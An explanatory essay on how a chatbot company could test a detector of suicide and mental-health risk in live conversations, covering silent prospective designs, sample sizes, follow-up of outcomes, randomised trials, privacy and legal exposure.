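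OpenAI's deliberately difficult pre-release tests cannot measure how often its models fail in ordinary traffic, but they might still predict how much a new model improves. The company reported improvements both on these tests and in ordinary traffic, compared with the version of GPT-5 it had released that August.

| Topic | Failures on the difficult test, old and new model | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in live traffic |
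|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

The tests got the direction of change right every time but overstated the improvement for two of the three topics. The failures counted here are poor replies rather than failures to detect danger, and the live estimates rely on an imperfect detector to find the relevant conversations.

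Anthropic has also studied live conversations with Clio, a tool that analyses them automatically while protecting users' privacy, and found that people who came for advice or company typically expressed more positive feelings as the conversation went on. This is encouraging, but it describes only what people wrote during the conversations, and some may have felt worse the next day.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates meant to recognise risk that emerges gradually. Testing whether such a system gives useful warning would require following users for some time after it scored them.

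### A prospective test, step by step

A company could adapt the Vanderbilt design to its own detector as follows.

1. **Define the outcome and the period.** The plan might count any suicide attempt that led to hospital treatment within 30 days. It also has to say who is eligible and fix the index times, for example at noon every Monday.
2. **Freeze the detector and the threshold.** Nobody changes the model, its instructions or the alarm level until the test ends. If the company has to update the detector, it starts a new test.
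3. **Score live conversations without acting on the scores.** The safeguards already in use continue as normal, and moderators do not see the new scores.
4. **Choose whom to follow.** If the company cannot follow everyone, it follows all flagged users and a random sample of the others, recording the chance that each had of being chosen.
5. **Find out what happened.** The people who look for outcomes do not know the scores, and they search equally hard for flagged and unflagged users.
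6. **Report everything together.** The results should include sensitivity, false positive rate and precision with their margins of error, and how long before the harm each correct flag came.

The period chosen in the first step can greatly change the result. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* tested a model on past records and flagged the 5% of patients with the highest scores. Precision for suicide deaths was 0.19% within 7 days of discharge and 1.6% within 180 days, while sensitivity was similar (41% and 45%). A company that chose the period after seeing the results could make its flags look eight times as precise.

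The test also has to be large. For a sensitivity of about s, the number of harmful cases needed to estimate it to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

If sensitivity is near 50%, estimating it within a margin of 10 percentage points takes about 96 harmful cases. How many cases the company must score to find that many depends on what it counts as harm.

| What counts as harm | Assumed rate | Needed for 96 cases |
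|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% of weekly users | 64,000 users |
| A harm that follows 1 conversation in 10,000 | 0.01% of conversations | 960,000 conversations |
| Death by suicide within 30 days | About 1 in 120,000 users | About 12 million users |

The test in the first row would be by far the easiest to run, because clinicians would read the conversations and no one would have to trace the users. But it would only measure how well the detector finds people who write about suicide. Reducing the margin of error from 10 points to 5 would require four times as many cases in every row.

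Following up only a sample of unflagged users saves work but makes the result less certain. Suppose the 960,000 conversations include 96 harmful ones, and the detector flags 48 of them, along with 1% of the harmless ones. The company follows up all 9,647 flagged conversations and a tenth of the rest. It should find about five of the 48 missed cases, each counted as ten. Finding five would give an estimated sensitivity of 49%, but finding three would give 62% and finding seven would give 41%. Sampling more heavily from conversations that scored just below the threshold would help if most of the missed cases are there.

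### Outcomes that the company never learns

A large chatbot company could easily score a million conversations, but it would rarely find out what happened to the people who wrote them. Anthropic has procedures for safety concerns that reach it outside its automated detection, such as user reports and third-party referrals. Companies also learn of harms through lawsuits. OpenAI has said that plaintiffs' lawyers told a California court they intend to file a number of new mental health cases. Harms that reach a company in these ways are already selected by outcome, so they cannot replace following up with the people whose conversations were scored.

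Even the Vanderbilt team did not see attempts that led to treatment elsewhere, and it had no data on causes of death. Walsh and colleagues argue that such gaps make their model look worse than it is. They are right about precision, because an unseen attempt by a flagged patient counts as a false alarm. But the measured sensitivity could be too high. The model used the number of past hospital visits, and people who often go to Vanderbilt may be more likely both to score highly and to return there after an attempt. If so, the attempts the hospital never saw came disproportionately from patients with low scores.

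The same could happen with chatbots if heavy users get more flags and are also more likely to tell the chatbot that they survived an attempt. Looking for outcomes in the chats would then make the detector seem better than it is.

Walsh and colleagues suggest linking records across health systems, and were working with Tennessee's health department on a way to identify suicide deaths. A chatbot company could ask volunteers for permission to link their chats to their medical records. At the US rate that Ross and colleagues use, 175 attempts per 100,000 people a year, a company that followed 55,000 volunteers for a year could expect about 96 attempts. A study that size would be large but not unreasonable. Volunteers would differ from other users, and some might write less openly, so the company should compare volunteers' scores with other users' scores.

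### Responses that change the outcome

In a silent test, the new detector's scores aren't used, but the chatbot can still respond and prevent some of the harm, as hospital staff may have done at Vanderbilt.

Suppose 100 users would come to harm without any help, and the detector flags 50 of them. If the existing safeguards prevent a fifth of the harm among those 50 and none among the rest, 90 users will still come to harm, 40 of them flagged. The measured sensitivity will be 44% instead of 50%. The company can't just remove the safeguards to avoid this distortion, so it should record every banner, referral and human review, and state that its results apply to a service with those protections.

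Once the company starts acting on the flags, a randomised trial is the most reliable way to separate the accuracy of the detector from the effect of the response. The company could show every flagged user a helpline and also offer a randomly chosen half of them a call from a trained counsellor. If 1% of flagged users would otherwise attempt suicide during the trial, and the offer prevented 17% of attempts, the company would need about 49,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Few hospitals could find that many patients, but a company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users could find enough participants.

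### Privacy, and watching without acting

Following up on chatbot users means linking their most private conversations to what later happened to them. Vanderbilt's review board allowed the silent test without individual consent because asking every patient was not feasible, and the team kept the data within the hospital's own clinical systems. Chatbot users have less reason than hospital patients to expect such research, and the company would acquire medical information it did not previously have.

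An independent body could match the scores to outcomes instead. The company would send it coded identities and scores, a health authority would supply the outcomes, and the company would get back only the number of harms in each score range. Clio gives users some privacy when a company studies what they talk about, but its summaries of many conversations cannot show what later happened to any one user.

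The most serious objection to withholding scores during a test is that someone may die while the company holds a score that might have prompted help. The hospital could justify withholding scores because nobody yet knew whether they were accurate in live use, and patients still received ordinary care. The same argument applies to a new chatbot detector that runs alongside existing safeguards, but it does not justify turning those safeguards off or ignoring an explicit statement of intent that a reviewer happens to read. Reviewers need permission to act on such statements, and the evaluator should record when they do.

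A company could also avoid live observation by storing the conversations, freezing the detector, and running it a few months later on only the messages sent before each index time. Nobody would then have a warning and not use it while there was still time to act. But some users would have deleted their chats by then, and the company would have to make sure nobody had trained or adjusted the detector on what happened in the meantime. A critic could also object that choosing not to look for warnings is no better than seeing them and doing nothing.

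In a live test, an outside committee could review the results at fixed intervals and end the silent period early if the detector was clearly finding people the current safeguards missed. The committee should agree beforehand how strong the evidence has to be, because after a single death among the flagged users, almost any delay would look indefensible.

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid such tests. After a death, a stored score of 90% would look like a warning the company ignored, even if thousands of other users had the same score and came to no harm. Before their alert trial, the Vanderbilt researchers met with the hospital's lawyers to discuss clinicians' risk of liability. A chatbot company could publish its plan before the test, stating that the scores are unproven and listing the safeguards that remain in place. A court would then at least have an account of the decision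 written before the death.
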